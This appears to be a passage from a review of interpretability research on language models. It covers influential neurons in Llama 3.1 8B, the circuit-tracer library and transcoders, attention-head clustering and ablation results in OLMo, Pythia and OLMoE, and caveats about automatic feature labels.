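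This removes one of the main reasons for thinking single neurons are the wrong unit. If a behaviour depends on a few hundred neurons, researchers can locate it without an autoencoder and avoid the autoencoder's error nodes. But a small circuit may still be hard to read, because its neurons may be polysemantic. The case for autoencoders now depends less on whether a circuit needs fewer features than neurons, and more on whether the features are easier to interpret.

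Arora and colleagues also studied how the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons for the Dallas question and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one that makes the model more likely to name a capital. Changing the activity of any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, for instance, the model named the capital of another state.

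They then took one neuron from the group that favours naming a capital and tested it on 50 questions of this kind. By varying its activity between zero and twice its normal value, they could make the model name the state instead of the capital in most cases. This is one of the clearest examples of a single readable neuron that matters to the network. It doesn't show how common such neurons are, since the team chose 23 of the 257 for their clear descriptions and then tested the most influential one in its group.

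### Tools that trace a circuit from one prompt

Tracing circuits used to require a lot of specialised programming. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, a free software library that finds a circuit from a single prompt, displays it and lets the user intervene on its features. It works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and people can use it on some smaller models without writing code through the Neuronpedia website.

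The library uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing their own input. It holds the model's attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed at their values for the prompt. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of earlier features, so the library can calculate exactly how much each earlier feature contributes, much as Olah's team did using the weights into curve detectors.

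Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2-2B, which initially gave "Austin" a probability of 0.441. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California, taken from a similar question about Oakland, to 10 times their original value. "Sacramento" became the top answer, at 0.303, and "Austin" fell to 0.087. This is good evidence that the features can control which state the model uses. As with the sentiment neuron, it is not good evidence of how much the model normally relies on them.

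Fixing the attention patterns makes the calculation exact but leaves out how the model computes which words to attend to. Error nodes can also carry a large share of the signal, and each circuit describes only one prompt. Hanna and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to combine many circuits into an account of how a model performs a task.

### Groups of attention heads found without a task

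In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) tried to find circuits without choosing a task first. For each text, Xu recorded whether each attention head focused on a single word more strongly than usual, then grouped heads whose focus rose and fell together. Xu chose which group to test partly by the heads' known roles, then ablated that group and compared the damage with that from ablating five random groups of the same size.

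Two of the models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, are dense, meaning that they use all their weights for every word. The third, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word to a few of its many specialised sub-networks. These were the average changes in loss, where an increase means worse predictions:

| Model | Text | Heads in the group | Group removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
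| OLMo 1B | Artificial sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B | Artificial sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B | Ordinary text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B | Ordinary text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE | Ordinary text used to find the group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |
| OLMoE | Other ordinary text | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 |

Xu counts all four tests on the dense models as successes. The results on ordinary text are more convincing, because OLMo 1B was right only 1% of the time on the artificial sequences even before the ablation. Removing the group cut OLMo's accuracy on ordinary text from 27.8% to 10.4%, and Pythia's from 27.9% to 21.1%. However, both groups were in the first few layers, while the random heads could apparently come from any layer, so some of the difference may reflect how much early layers matter in general.

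When Xu grouped OLMoE's attention heads using all the ordinary text, the groups had almost no match with the heads' known roles. Xu then sorted the texts by which sub-networks had processed them. In one set of 637 texts, the groups matched the known roles much better than groups from randomly sorted texts did. Yet removing the most promising group improved the model's predictions, so heads can be active together without forming a circuit that the model needs.

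The failure is less clear-cut than Xu suggests. On those 637 texts, removing the group also lowered the right word's score by 1.52, and Xu treats such a drop as damage in the dense models. But this score is a weak measure by itself, because lowering every word's score equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. Accuracy on these texts fell by only 1.7 points, no more than expected from removing random heads. Xu tested only one mixture-of-experts model and always set the heads to zero, which might affect such models differently from dense ones.

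Xu also examined the models during training. In OLMo, one set of heads ended up attending strongly to the first word of a text. Early in training they did not do this, but removing them already reduced accuracy far more than removing random heads did. In Pythia, another set attended strongly to the previous word early in training, but removing them at that stage improved predictions. A clear attention pattern was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a set of heads to matter.

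### Labels for features chosen by effect

Choosing a feature by its effect doesn't guarantee that its label is right. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives examples from GPT-2 small completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the last two digits of the second year should be greater than 11. The researchers trained transcoders on the model and selected the features with the most influence on its likely answers.

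One of the most influential features responded most strongly just before later years in passages full of dates, which suggests it helps the model choose a year after one already mentioned. But when the researchers varied the starting year and calculated the feature's direct contribution to each possible answer, it mainly favoured numbers above 60, whatever the starting year. It would favour 62 even after 1790. The description "large numbers" therefore fits this calculation better than "later than the previous year". The calculation may be incomplete because it leaves out the feature's interactions with other features, but researchers looking only at the strongest examples would have missed the disagreement.

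Another influential feature favoured small numbers, which are usually wrong answers for this task. Goodfire selected all these features using one prompt, and some might not have ranked as highly over many prompts.

Automatic descriptions of neurons can also miss what matters. One neuron that mattered for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B was described as responding to words for qualities or categories. Arora and colleagues read the neuron's examples and found that it responded to plural nouns in several languages, which explains its role much better. Marks and colleagues noticed a similar mistake among their human raters, who often described a feature by subject ("text about politics") and overlooked grammar ("plural nouns").

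Knowing which output a feature affects can help a reader notice what an automatic label missed. It can also lead the reader to see a connection to the task that isn't there. A label such as "plural nouns" still needs testing on new sentences, including some with singular nouns and some unrelated to verb agreement.
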